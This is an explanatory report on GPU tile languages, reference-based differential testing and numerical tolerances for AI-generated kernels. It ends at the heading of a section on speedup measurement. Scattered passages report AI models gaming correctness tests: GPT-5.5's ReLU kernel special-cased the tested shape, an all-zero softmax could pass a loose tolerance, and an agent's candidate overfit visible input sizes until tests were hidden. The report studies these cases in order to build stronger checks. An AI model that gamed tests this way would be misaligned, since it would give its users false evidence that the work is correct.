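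Other languages and libraries expose different amounts of low-level detail. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *TileBench* that TileLang, ThunderKittens and Tilus work with tiles but also expose layouts, scheduling and low-level parallelism. NVIDIA's CuTe helps programmers describe how tensors are laid out in memory while still writing CUDA.

### What the readable version costs

The choice among Python, Julia and Rust has almost no effect on the speed of tile kernels. In 2026 NVIDIA used AI agents to translate the 24 public operators of TileGym, a collection of tile kernels, from cuTile Python into Rust. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that the Rust versions averaged 99.5% of the original performance across 347 matched configurations on a B200 system, counting only time on the GPU. Both languages use the same compiler, so this figure doesn't measure how much speed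 tile code loses against hand-written CUDA. Besard (2026) reports in *cuTile.jl 0.3* that the Julia version matches or beats cuTile Python on every kernel the project ships, although several had lagged by 5–15% three months earlier.

A comparison with cuBLAS better shows how much speed is lost by working in tiles. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* reports that cuTile Rust reached 98% of cuBLAS's speed on matrix multiplication on a B200, about the same as cuTile Python. The paper also proves that code in the safe part of the language has no data races under CUDA Tile's memory model. Run-time checks are still needed to catch reads and writes outside an array, but the compiler removes the checks it can prove redundant.

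Compiler engineers have worked hardest on matrix multiplication, so results for it probably overstate how well tile languages perform in general. Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, cite earlier work in which Triton kernels typically ran 5–15% slower than hand-optimised ones when memory traffic was the bottleneck. They add that Halide, TVM and similar systems have not replaced hand-optimised CUDA in production inference engines, the software that runs trained models.

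*TileBench* covers a wider range, with 45 operators that people wrote in both Triton and cuTile for a B200. For each operator, Cui and colleagues calculated the maximum speed the hardware allows, based on the chip's peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth, whichever limits the operator more. For example, adding two lists of 32-bit numbers moves 12 bytes per addition, so at the measured bandwidth of 6,539 gigabytes per second, no kernel could do more than about 545 billion additions per second. After autotuning, only 7 of the 45 Triton kernels and 5 of the 45 cuTile kernels reached 80% of their limits.

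That may overstate how much speed is lost for readability, because the benchmark has no hand-written CUDA version of each operator, and experts might miss some of those limits too. PyTorch, which calls NVIDIA's hand-tuned libraries for some operations, is a more useful comparison. Triton was faster than PyTorch on 36 operators, and cuTile was faster on 33. Cui and colleagues found that PyTorch could be faster when it called vendor code for convolution, matrix multiplication or sorting, or a specialised attention kernel. Tile languages did best where no one had already tuned that exact combination of steps by hand.

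### The layers added underneath

Fast code is hardest to write in a tile language on a new chip. When Triton first supported Blackwell in early 2025, NVIDIA reported that Triton's matrix multiplications used the chip poorly if K, the dimension summed over, was small. Programmers could work around this by subdividing the tiles by hand, and NVIDIA expected the compiler to do this eventually.

Triton's developers have since added Gluon, a lower-level language on the same compiler stack. Akeley and colleagues write that the developers had to, because Triton's speed had fallen far behind the best code for Blackwell. Akeley and colleagues have an interest in saying this, since their Exo-GPU is a rival design. Triton's *Gluon Overview* says more mildly that advanced kernels can "trade convenience for control". In both accounts, some programmers needed to make decisions that Triton didn't let them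 make.

The blog post *Gluon When Triton Isn't Low Level Enough* shows the difference on a kernel that only copies numbers from one place to another. The Triton version has four lines in its body. The Gluon version needs the same four plus this:

```
layout = gl.BlockedLayout(
    size_per_thread=[1],
    threads_per_warp=[32],
    warps_per_cta=[4],
    order=[0]
)
```

A reader must now know that a block (`cta` in the code) has four warps of 32 threads, and that each thread holds one number at a time. None of this affects which numbers the kernel copies.

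Gluon also offers warp specialization, in which different warps of a block do different jobs. One warp can fetch the next tile while others multiply the current one. Triton's *Warp Specialization* explains that this requires extra synchronisation, increases pressure on registers, and sometimes uses more shared memory. A reader has to follow several programs at once and work out when each waits for another.

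Code written below the compiler can be faster still. When Costa and colleagues had a language model bypass Triton's compiler, the largest gains came from transformations that the compiler doesn't perform. An attention kernel ran 1.37 times as fast as tuned Triton after the model gave each thread a complete row of one intermediate table. Triton programmers normally can't specify this, because the compiler decides which thread holds which data.

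The Triton source did not change in these experiments, however, so it stayed as readable as before. Readers do need some other assurance that the PTX matches it.

### Which rules a project can afford

A project can choose its surface language almost freely, and can require one that rules out data races. In September, NVIDIA's *Introducing CUDA Rust* (2026) announced two forms of support for writing GPU kernels in Rust.

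The speed lost by requiring tile-level code by default is acceptable for most work. The loss should be a few percent on large matrix multiplications, and the source no longer contains the thread indices and barriers where many mistakes occur. AI models can follow this rule too. Given ten attempts per operator, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote Triton kernels that passed the tests and beat PyTorch on 38 of *TileBench*'s 45 operators. In cuTile, they did so on 36 and 33 respectively, and used more tokens. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models may know cuTile less well, though the experiment can't distinguish this from differences between the languages.

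A complete ban on lower-level code would slow programs, most of all on the newest chips and in irregular operations whose memory addresses depend on the data. A better rule would require evidence that the speed gain justifies an exception, and would keep the exception small. Tools increasingly allow this kind of exception. NVIDIA's *Combine Tile Code and SIMT Library Calls in One Kernel* (2026) describes kernels written mostly in tiles that call thread-level library functions where needed. A reviewer could then focus mostly on those calls.

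Separating the algorithm from the schedule helps readers most, because they can ignore the schedule when they only want to know what the code computes. But it works only for calculations the language can express. Halide, for example, requires loop bounds that don't depend on the values the loop computes, so it suits image filters better than a search that stops when it finds a match.

### What stays unread

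None of these rules controls the machine code a compiler produces. *TileBench* includes a kernel that moves 8-bit numbers to new positions, written with the same structure in Triton and cuTile. Both versions find each position by dividing by a fixed size and taking the remainder. Triton's compiler turns the division into a fast multiplication. The cuTile compiler added instructions to guard against negative numbers, although a size is never negative, and the cuTile version executed 87 million instructions, compared with 5 million for Triton. A reader comparing the two sources would have had no reason to expect this difference, which the team found by profiling and disassembling the code.

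Compiler updates can greatly change the machine code a program compiles to. JuliaGPU's *cuTile.jl 0.2* (2026) reports that one new optimisation cut a normalisation kernel from 10,036 machine instructions to 3,253, which is still more than most people would read.

The same source code can also be compiled for the GPU in different ways. NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes a second path for Triton code, which goes through CUDA Tile's intermediate language instead of PTX. Users choose the path with an environment variable, so they can replace most of the compiler without changing the file that a reviewer approved.

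## Can a simple reference version stand in for reading the fast one?

A programmer who can't follow a fast routine can often follow a slow one that computes the same thing. Many projects keep such a slow version, called the reference implementation, next to the fast one and treat it as the definition of the right result. A test program can then run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which is called differential testing. With these tests, people need to read only the slow version. This works only as far as the tests can show that the two versions agree, and only if the reference is right.

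### C code beside the assembly

FFmpeg, a widely used library for audio and video, and dav1d, a decoder for the AV1 video format, keep plain C versions of routines that specialists have rewritten in assembly. A tool called checkasm compares the two. According to VideoLAN's *checkasm*, the tool's home page, the current version descends from copies inside dav1d, FFmpeg and the video encoder x264. The page includes a test for a routine that adds two lists of 8-bit numbers. With its variables renamed and comments removed, the central loop is:

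```
for (int n = 1; n <= 1024; n *= 2) {
    CLEAR_BUF(out_c);
    CLEAR_BUF(out_asm);
    checkasm_call_ref(out_c, a, b, n);
    checkasm_call_new(out_asm, a, b, n);
    checkasm_check1d(uint16_t, out_c, out_asm, n, "sum");
}
```

The `ref` call runs the C version, the `new` call runs the assembly, and the last line compares the n sums. The lists `a` and `b` hold both random and extreme values. Large values matter because an 8-bit number can't exceed 255. An assembly routine that added 200 and 100 in 8 bits would return 44 instead of 300, yet it would pass any test whose values all stayed below 128.

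`CLEAR_BUF` fills both outputs with the byte 0xAA. In a sample failure on VideoLAN's page, the last 4 of 64 output bytes are still 0xAA, so the routine must have stopped early. Without clearing, those bytes might have held correct values from an earlier run.

Assembly can also break rules that a C function cannot express. A routine must restore certain registers to their values from before the call, and it must not damage the stack, where functions keep temporary data. A C compiler handles both. checkasm tests for them separately and reports each register that a routine failed to restore.

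The loop above tries only powers of two, from 1 to 1,024. A routine that handles eight numbers at a time could still fail at length 12, where four numbers remain after a full group of eight. The image-block example in FFmpeg's *Writing Tests* also uses powers of two, from 4 by 4 to 128 by 128. That suits video codecs, whose blocks mostly come in those sizes, but a general list routine also needs tests at the lengths in between.

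### A reference that calls a library

For AI-written kernels, the reference is usually PyTorch code, as in KernelBench. The codec's C version of the addition contains the whole calculation, while a PyTorch reference for softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, only calls a library function. Readers have to know what that function does, including on unusual inputs. A PyTorch update can also change the code behind the call, so a project that relies on such a reference should record which PyTorch version it used.

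Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, instead used a separate script for each operation. Each script computes the answer with 64-bit numbers (fp64) and then rounds it to the type under test, so the reference's rounding errors are tiny compared with those of a 16-bit or 32-bit kernel. Sarkar acknowledges that the result need not match a particular library's guarantees.

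### Choosing the inputs

A tester has to start with shapes that fit together: if one matrix is M by K, the other must be K by N. Sarkar's program describes each operation in terms of these shared sizes. It picks a value for each size from a list of round and awkward numbers, including 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. If a kernel works in blocks of 1,024, the size 1,025 leaves one element for the last block.

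The tests should then repeat the same shapes in every number type the kernel accepts. The largest 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504, so squaring 300 overflows. A kernel that keeps its running total in the same type as its inputs can pass in 32 bits but fail in 16.

Even a kernel with the wrong formula can closely match the reference on inputs from some distributions. RMSNorm, a common step in language models, divides a list of numbers by the square root of its mean square. If a kernel leaves out the square root, the mistake barely shows on standard normal inputs, because their mean square is close to 1. If the inputs are three times as large, the kernel divides by about 9 instead of 3, so its outputs are about a third of the correct size.

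*KernelBench-Verified* runs each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs catch a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. The original test missed this because it drew only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

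Random inputs also need a seed, the number from which a program generates them, so that someone can repeat a failure. checkasm prints its seed when a test fails, and running it with that seed reproduces the inputs. It normally picks a new seed for each run. A fixed seed would make results easy to reproduce, but it would test the same values every time, and a model that could run the tests might fit its kernel to them.

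The last step is to compare the outputs element by element. Integers should match exactly, while fractional numbers need a tolerance that allows for harmless rounding differences. NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as zero divided by zero, needs its own rule because it doesn't equal anything, even another NaN.

### Nine planted bugs

Sarkar tried this method on 24 small kernels, 15 correct and 9 with a planted bug of a kind language models are known to make. Each kernel ran on 30 inputs in each of two number types. The varied inputs and fp64 reference exposed all nine bugs and flagged none of the correct kernels. A test at one fixed shape accepted all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar then added one more correct kernel and one more faulty one, and got the same verdicts on five different GPUs.

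One of the bugs was in a softmax kernel, which divides each number's exponential by the total of all the exponentials. Like the failed fusion kernel in *KernelBenchX*, it padded short lists with zeros too early, which made the total too large. For a list of three zeros, one padding zero turns each output from a third into a quarter. Padding with minus infinity would avoid this, because its exponential is zero. The bug appeared on lists of 3 numbers but not on lists of 256, which needed no padding. The kernel failed 6 of the 10 tests that used only awkward sizes and none of the 10 that used only regular sizes.

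Sarkar's companion paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), compares seven ways of choosing inputs on 26 kernels. Sarkar reports that without the awkward sizes, the tests found none of the bugs that depend on shape.

Other cases are less convincing. One kernel for GELU, another common function, leaves out a factor of one half, so for an input of 1 it returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84. With KernelBench's original tolerance of about 0.01, even a fixed-shape test should reject this kernel on ordinary inputs. Sarkar says the fixed-shape test missed such bugs because its tolerance was larger than the error they caused, but doesn't say what the tolerance was. The softmax result doesn't have this problem, because its faulty kernel gives the right answer at 256.

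The collection is also small, and Sarkar chose the bugs, test sizes and tolerances. It shows that certain mistakes can pass a fixed-shape test, but not how often models make them.

### How much of the reference counts

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested a much larger collection that they hadn't written themselves. It contained 2,638 machine-generated kernels that had already passed another project's checks. KernelBench's standard test accepted 93.7% of them, but 39.5% failed at least one check that involves no numerical tolerance, such as whether repeated runs give identical output.

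Most of these failures came from a single check, which placed NaNs and infinities in the input and required the kernel to return them in the same places as the PyTorch reference. Many kernels returned ordinary numbers there. Without this check, the failure rate drops from 39.5% to 8.7%.

The fairer figure depends on how much of the reference's behaviour counts as a requirement. Shah and Shrestha argue that all of it does, because each kernel is presented as a drop-in replacement for specific PyTorch code, though they acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs. Their position makes sense for training, where a NaN is often the first sign that something has gone wrong and a kernel that replaces it with an ordinary number hides the problem. Developers who only pass finite numbers to a kernel could reasonably drop the requirement, but they should record that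 decision next to the reference.

They also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 plainly broken, 8 wrong only under a strict enough tolerance, and 7 outside the scope of the test. Automatic verdicts based on a reference therefore need some checking too.

### When the reference is at fault

*KernelBench-Verified* found that three of KernelBench's 250 references always return zero. Such code is easy to write by accident. For example, a program that reduces each row to one number and then subtracts the row's mean always produces zeros, because a single number equals its own mean. A kernel that ignored its input and wrote zeros would pass any number of tests against such a reference. Running the reference alone on varied inputs and checking that its output changes would catch the faulty reference.

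A reference can also return an answer for inputs that have no correct one. Shah and Shrestha ran their own kernels through the same tests and found that one kernel accepted two inputs whose sizes didn't match. The reference accepted them too, although the calculation is undefined for them. Shah and Shrestha had to add a size check to both the kernel and the reference.

If the same person or model writes both versions, both may contain the same mistake. Vu and Tan found bugs in published GPU libraries that had survived partly because some existing tests shared the faulty logic of the code they tested. For their own comparisons, they sometimes had an AI agent write the plain reference under their direction. That saves work, but a person still needs to compare the reference with the mathematical definition or with an independent implementation.

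References can also go out of date. Suppose a team changes a constant in its model's normalisation step but forgets to update the reference. A kernel that uses the old constant will keep passing, and a correct new one may fail.

### What the outputs leave out

Comparing outputs doesn't show what a kernel does to other memory. Vu and Tan describe a kernel from the flash-linear-attention library that always writes 4,096 results, even when the output has room for only 64. The 64 that fit match the reference, but the other 4,032 overwrite whatever follows the output in memory.

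checkasm can catch some writes like this by surrounding the output with padding and comparing the padding too. Fast routines sometimes write a little too far on purpose, because they work in fixed-size groups. Storsjö (2021), in *checkasm*, a change to dav1d's copy of the tool, let tests allow writes up to a rounded-up width but no further. The C version alone couldn't have told anyone that this was acceptable.

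A kernel can also depend on memory that isn't among its declared inputs. In the Triton-distributed library, Vu and Tan found a kernel that adds partial sums into an output cell without first setting the cell to zero. The result is right if the cell already contains zero during testing, but too large by 7 if it contains 7 from an earlier calculation. Filling the output with a known non-zero value before each test, as checkasm does, would expose the mistake.

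Another fault appears only on the second call. One matrix multiplication that Shah and Shrestha examined returned its result in the same memory each time, so each new result overwrote the previous one. A test that checks each result immediately and then discards it would not catch this.

Some differences appear in the output only for inputs that random tests almost never produce. The function hardshrink sets numbers from −0.5 to 0.5, including both endpoints, to zero and leaves others unchanged. A version in the attorch library leaves 0.5 unchanged too. Comparing its output with the reference's reveals this bug only if the test tries exactly 0.5. Vu and Tan estimate that differential testing could expose only 47 of the 82 bugs they found, even if it tried every possible input value.

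The reference sets no limit on running time or memory use either. Of the correct kernels GPT-5.5 wrote for *KernelBench-Verified*, 28% had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. A project that needs such limits has to state and measure them separately.

### Databricks' checks before deployment

In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, published by the data and AI company Databricks, Li, Khudia and Jin describe the company's Proteus system, in which AI agents propose kernels for running a particular language model, Qwen 3.5 122B. Proteus times a candidate only if it compiles and matches a reference that Proteus controls. It then times the fastest candidates again before using them as starting points for the next round.

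The team kept some tests hidden from the agents after an early candidate did well on the visible input sizes but poorly on others. Proteus also clears compiled code left over from earlier attempts and automatically flags implausible results, such as speedups of more than 100 times. Li and colleagues write that they spent their early design work on these checks rather than the prompts, and that checking now limits how fast the system can work.

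Proteus ties each fast kernel to the shape on which it passed its tests. One winning kernel, for example, is only for batches of 4 with keys and values of 128 numbers each. This reduces the risk from untested shapes, provided the surrounding software sends all other shapes to other kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* keeps KernelBench's fixed shapes to allow this kind of specialisation.

Li and colleagues report that their kernels ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They don't report how many wrong kernels the checks rejected or how many got through, so their account doesn't show how reliable the checks are.

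## When do two different numerical answers both count as correct?

A test that compares a fast kernel with a reference needs a rule for how far their answers may differ. Requiring an exact match is too strict for fractional numbers, because adding them in a different order can change how the sum rounds.

In the ordinary 32-bit format, fp32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding discards the 1. Subtracting first and adding the 1 last gives 1. GPU programmers routinely reorder sums so that many threads can add at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, adds them in randomly shuffled orders and gets 102 different totals.

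### How large the error can be

Each fp32 operation rounds its result by a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 parts in 100 million. If s is the exact sum of n terms and ŝ the computed one, the standard worst-case bound is

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|$$

as long as nu is less than 1. The bound holds for any order of addition. In the example above, n is 3 and the absolute values add up to about 200 million, so the bound allows an error of about 36, and both 0 and 1 are well inside it. The allowance depends on the size of the terms, not the size of the result. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the result may be tiny while the error is not.

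In the worst case, every rounding goes in the same direction. If the errors are random and average zero, they partly cancel, and the factor n·u shrinks to roughly λ√n·u, where λ is a safety factor chosen according to how sure one wants to be. For a million terms, the multiplier of u falls from 1,000,000 to a few thousand.

*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives a case where the random model, which treats rounding errors as independent, fails. A program rounds the number 1 + 3/512 to bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, which changes it by 1/512. It then multiplies 4,096 ones by the rounded number and adds up the results. The same error enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. The random model would allow an error of only 1.42 and reject a correct program.

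### Tolerances

Most kernel tests use a simpler rule. With o for the kernel's output and r for the reference's, each element must satisfy

$$|o - r| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot|r|$$

The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most for results near zero, and the relative tolerance, rtol, matters most for large ones. KernelBench sets both to 0.0001 for fp32, so a result of 100 may be off by up to 0.0101.

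KernelBench's softmax task shows what can go wrong when the results are small. Each row holds 393,216 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Martínez and Sorensen audited the benchmark's tests and proved that a kernel can pass this one by writing nothing but zeros. Every exponential lies between 1 and e, so each row's total is at least 393,216, and no output can exceed

$$\frac{e}{393{,}216} \approx 0.0000069$$

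That is about 7 in a million, while atol alone allows an error of 100 in a million. The zeros would also pass with PyTorch's default atol of 10 in a million.

Less obvious mistakes also passed. One kernel lacked a barrier, another skipped half of the output positions, and a third stored every value one place too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, the last two had errors of 7.7 and 6.5 in 10,000, both above the tolerance.

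Martínez and Sorensen say that inputs between 0 and 10 would also make the all-zero kernel fail. Their proof no longer applies to such inputs, but the kernel would still normally pass, because the exponentials would average about 2,200 and the largest would be about 22,000, so the largest output in a row would be only about 25 in a million. Shorter rows do solve the problem, since the outputs in a row of 1,000 average 1 in 1,000. Setting atol to zero would solve it too, but the test would then reject correct kernels whenever cancellation brings a result close to zero.

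### A textbook product that is off by 53.5

The audit also found that some correct kernels fail the correctness check. KernelBench's fourth task multiplies a matrix by a vector, and each output is the sum of 1,048,576 products. When Martínez and Sorensen ran the naive matrix kernel on it, treating the vector as a matrix with one column, the largest difference from PyTorch's answer was 53.5.

They describe this as an error "on outputs of order one", but the outputs must be far larger. *KernelBench-Verified* notes that the standard test draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1. The product of two such inputs averages a quarter, so about a million of these products sum to roughly 262,000. An error of 53.5 is about 2 parts in 10,000. The tolerance for a result of that size is about 26, so the kernel's error is about twice what is allowed.

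The naive kernel adds the products one after another. When its running total passes 131,072, about half a million additions remain. Neighbouring fp32 numbers are then 1/64 apart, so each addition can introduce a rounding error of up to 1/128. PyTorch's library adds in a different, unspecified order. Fast libraries usually sum smaller groups first, which keeps most running totals small.

Martínez and Sorensen then changed only the method of addition. They used compensated summation, in which the program stores the part lost to rounding in a second variable and includes it in the next addition. The largest difference from PyTorch fell to about 0.03, roughly the gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers of this size.

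They write that nobody can tell in advance whether the naive kernel or PyTorch is closer to the true answer. Their experiment nearly settles the question for this task. The error of compensated summation hardly grows with the number of terms, so if PyTorch's result is within 0.03 of the compensated sum, nearly all of the 53.5 difference must come from the naive kernel. That kernel computes the right function less accurately than it could, and whether a test should reject it depends on how much accuracy the kernel's users need.

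### TF32 as part of the specification

Five Triton matrix multiplications failed for another reason. Triton's multiplication function, `tl.dot`, uses TF32 by default for fp32 inputs on recent NVIDIA GPUs. This reduced-precision tensor core mode cuts each input from 23 mantissa bits to 10 before multiplying, but still adds the products in fp32. Rounding to 10 bits can change an input by about 1 part in 2,000, which alone exceeds KernelBench's relative tolerance.

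The five kernels needed tolerances between 7.28 and 9.15 in 10,000. When Martínez and Sorensen set `input_precision="ieee"`, which forces full fp32 multiplication, all five passed without any other change but ran considerably slower.

Someone who asks for an fp32 matrix multiplication may be content with either version, but should know which one they have. The reference can be ambiguous too. In PyTorch, a single call to `torch.set_float32_matmul_precision('high')` turns on TF32 for the whole program, so the same reference file can give either kind of answer. A team should record this setting along with the PyTorch version. (The setting also changes PyTorch's speed, and so any speedup measured against it.)

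*KernelBench-Verified* instead loosened both tolerances to 1 in 1,000. The share of Level 1 tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved rose from 71% to 95%, and GPT-5.5's from 83% to 99%. The paper justifies the change partly by estimating that summing a million terms gives a typical error of 1.2 in 10,000, but it uses a value for the unit roundoff u that is twice the correct one. The correct figure is about 0.6 in 10,000, which is within the old tolerance. The case for the looser setting therefore depends on the paper's further point that several such steps in a row can bring the error to about 6 in 10,000.

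The choice of tolerance also affects which kernels count toward an average. GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 1 rose from 0.90 to 1.25 under the stricter tolerance, because the test removed many slow kernels that add up long lists.

Some mistakes pass under either setting. In a kernel for hinge loss, a measure of prediction error, Kimi K2.6 applied each target to a row of the matrix instead of a column. The task averages more than a billion numbers into one. On the original random inputs, the right and wrong averages should typically differ by only about 1 in 100,000.

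### Six possible rules

A project can define a correct answer in at least six ways, and each makes its own kind of mistake.

| Rule | Can wrongly accept | Can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed tolerance | The all-zero softmax | Kernels that add in another order |
| A tolerance for each operation and number type | Faults smaller than the error on the hardest inputs | Correct kernels on inputs harder than the calibration set |
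| Limited error against an fp64 result | Kernels that don't match an existing model's rounding | Kernels that copy that rounding on purpose |
| A proved error bound | Faults that stay inside the bound | Correct kernels on hardware that breaks the proof's assumptions |
| Equality over the real numbers | Formulas that lose all accuracy in fp32 | Deliberate approximations |
| Bitwise equality with the reference | The reference's own mistakes | Most reordered sums |

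Developers tend to loosen fixed tolerances over time. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in Liger-Kernel, a library of Triton kernels for training, has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. A test in vLLM allowed absolute and relative errors of 0.5 for most settings. A kernel with a wrong memory offset passed that test, partly because of the loose tolerance and partly because the test compared only a small part of the output.

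### Tolerances for each operation

Sarkar reports that hand-picked tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times looser than the errors kernels actually make, and instead sets a separate tolerance for each operation and number type. *MKEvolve* (2026) sets its tolerances by running a correct version 20 times, taking the largest error and adding three standard deviations. For a kernel that chains several operations, it checks every intermediate result, because later steps can partly hide an earlier error.

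An operation's error depends partly on its input, though both methods assume that each operation has a characteristic error. Shi looked at RMSNorm's backward pass, which computes gradients for training, in bf16. To accept every correct version, a test needed tolerances of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs and 0.125 on rows of numbers close to zero, because dividing by the size of an almost-zero row magnifies every rounding error. A single tolerance that covers both kinds of row is 20 times looser than the ordinary rows need.

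Shi set each tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors from earlier correct runs, but these tolerances still rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs, depending on the library.

### Comparing with fp64

The reference answer is sometimes less accurate than the output of the kernel being tested. For one RMSNorm gradient, the 64-bit answer was 0.0014649 and Liger's kernel returned 0.0014648, but PyTorch's bf16 reference returned 0.0018158, about 24% too high. Under PyTorch's default tolerances, the kernel would fail because its result differs too much from the less accurate reference. In Shi's tests, those defaults rejected 24% of runs of correct Liger kernels.

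An fp64 reference removes this fault, though a tester still has to choose a tolerance. It can also be the wrong standard. Liger's developers changed their kernel for GEGLU, an activation function, to round an intermediate value in the same place as the version from Hugging Face, the main public collection of models. The old kernel was more accurate and passes an fp64 check, but someone who wants to reproduce an existing model's outputs may still prefer the new one.

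### An error bound for every output

Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate allowance for each output number. The tester writes the reference as a series of operations and states the number format of each result. numoracle runs this reference in fp64 and tracks an error bound for every value. Each rounding adds to the bound, multiplication scales it, and a sum combines the bounds of its terms. The tool also records where each error came from, so it treats the 4,096 errors in the bf16 example as one error repeated. It doesn't specify the order of addition, so a kernel may split a sum among threads in any way. However, an extra rounding to 16 bits partway through counts as a departure from the stated formats.

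Shi tested numoracle on 13 operators from three libraries. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. On one GPU, it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four common fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. Shi also tuned 400 tolerance settings for the Liger kernels. Those that kept false alarms to 1% or less on every group of inputs caught at most 31 of 53 faults, compared with numoracle's 50. A tolerance chosen using the test results themselves caught 52, but it rejected more than half of the correct runs on rows close to zero.

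This is good evidence that the allowance should depend on the input. But the tests are Shi's own, and most of the faults are mechanical edits to the source, so the detection rate could differ for mistakes that language models make.

The proof behind the bounds also assumes, in the normal mode, that rounding errors average zero. Under that assumption, it guarantees at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per call. A stricter mode drops the assumption but gives wider bounds, and in one replay of a real bug it lost all 20 detections on one group of inputs. Both modes depend on how accurately the GPU computes exponentials and adds products, which Shi could only measure on samples. In one stress test, an A100's tensor cores dropped small products next to a very large one, and the error reached almost twice what an earlier version of the tool allowed.

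Even a tight bound can also miss a fault if the test inputs don't expose it. Normalisation kernels add a small constant, ε, to avoid dividing by zero. Adding it in the wrong place changes ordinary outputs by about 1 in a million, which is within the bound. On rows close to zero, the same mistake changes the result enormously, and numoracle caught every instance there.

### Equality over the real numbers

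Vu and Tan allow no numerical tolerance. They ask whether two kernels would give the same answer in exact real arithmetic. A kernel that only reorders a sum therefore passes, but one with a mistake in the formula fails, however small the effect.

Vu and Tan found six bugs in published libraries that produced errors smaller than the tolerance a correct kernel needs. In one, FlagGems' instance normalisation kernel stores 1/√(variance + ε) and later recovers the variance from it. Squaring and inverting the stored number gives the variance plus ε, so the kernel should subtract ε, but it adds ε again. With ε at 0.00001, a common choice, a variance of 1 becomes 1.00002, an error too small to fail a test with any practical tolerance. A variance of 0.00001 becomes 0.00003, three times too large. Vu and Tan warn that such errors could build up over millions of training steps and make training fail,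 though they give no example of this happening.

A formula can be correct over the real numbers and still give a wrong answer in fp32. One formula for variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The variance of 10,000 and 10,002 is 1, but in fp32 both terms round to 100,020,000, so the formula gives 0. Subtracting the average from each number first gives −1 and 1, whose squares average to the correct 1. GPT-5.5 used the first formula in a KernelBench kernel. The kernel passed on the original inputs, but its output was off by as much as 0.236 when *KernelBench-Verified* multiplied those inputs by 3.

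Equality over the real numbers accepts both formulas, as well as the naive matrix-vector kernel, TF32 and even lower precision. Most of Martínez and Sorensen's machine-checked proofs for their own kernels have the same limitation, since they relate the output to exact arithmetic without bounding the error. The rule can also be too strict. GELU has a widely used approximate form that differs slightly from the exact one, so the rule would reject one of them even if either is acceptable for a project.

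A project with the resources should use both this rule and an error bound, because the rule catches small mistakes in the formula and the bound catches formulas that handle rounding badly.

### The same bits every time

Requiring a kernel's output to match a reference bit for bit makes sense for an operation that doesn't round, such as taking a maximum. Requiring this for sums would rule out most of the reordering that makes kernels fast. A weaker requirement is that a kernel produce the same bits every time it runs on the same input.

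Many GPU kernels already give identical results each time they run on the same input. Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got the same result every time. When results do vary, the cause is usually atomic additions, where many threads add to the same memory cell in whatever order they finish. A program can avoid these by storing partial sums separately and combining them in a fixed order, usually with little loss of speed.

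Shah and Shrestha count a kernel that gives different answers on different runs as wrong under any tolerance. This rule helps catch data races, which often make results vary between runs, but it is too strict as a general definition. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a few common operations, including PyTorch's `scatter_add`, become much slower without atomic additions, and the small variations in their results are ordinary rounding. A project can reasonably allow these variations if it says so.

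A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its kernels are repeatable. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. When there are few rows to process, a fast kernel splits each row's sum among several processors so that none is idle, which changes the order of addition. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The two results for the shared row differed by up to 1,669. This was less than one part in a million of the sum of the terms' absolute values, which was about 2 billion.

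Small differences like this can change the text a user sees. When two possible next words have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything after that word may be different. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU model can all change a model's responses, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

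A batch-invariant kernel adds up each row in the same order regardless of batch size. Testers can therefore run a row alone, run it again in a large batch, and require identical bits instead of allowing a tolerance. This check would also catch a kernel that mixes data from one user's row into another's. Passing it doesn't show that the answer is right, and the bits may still change with a new GPU or a new version of PyTorch.

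Batch-invariant kernels are considerably slower. mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a commentary on the lab's post, quotes the lab's timings. A job that took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant versions, and 42 after the lab improved the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that most slowdowns in SGLang, another program for running language models, were between 25% and 45%, with an average of about 34% for two of SGLang's attention kernels. Engineers who need to reproduce a failure or repeat a training run exactly may accept the slowdown, but in an ordinary chat service it would cancel much of the speed that the faster kernels were meant to provide.

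## How is a speedup measured, and how does the measurement go wrong?

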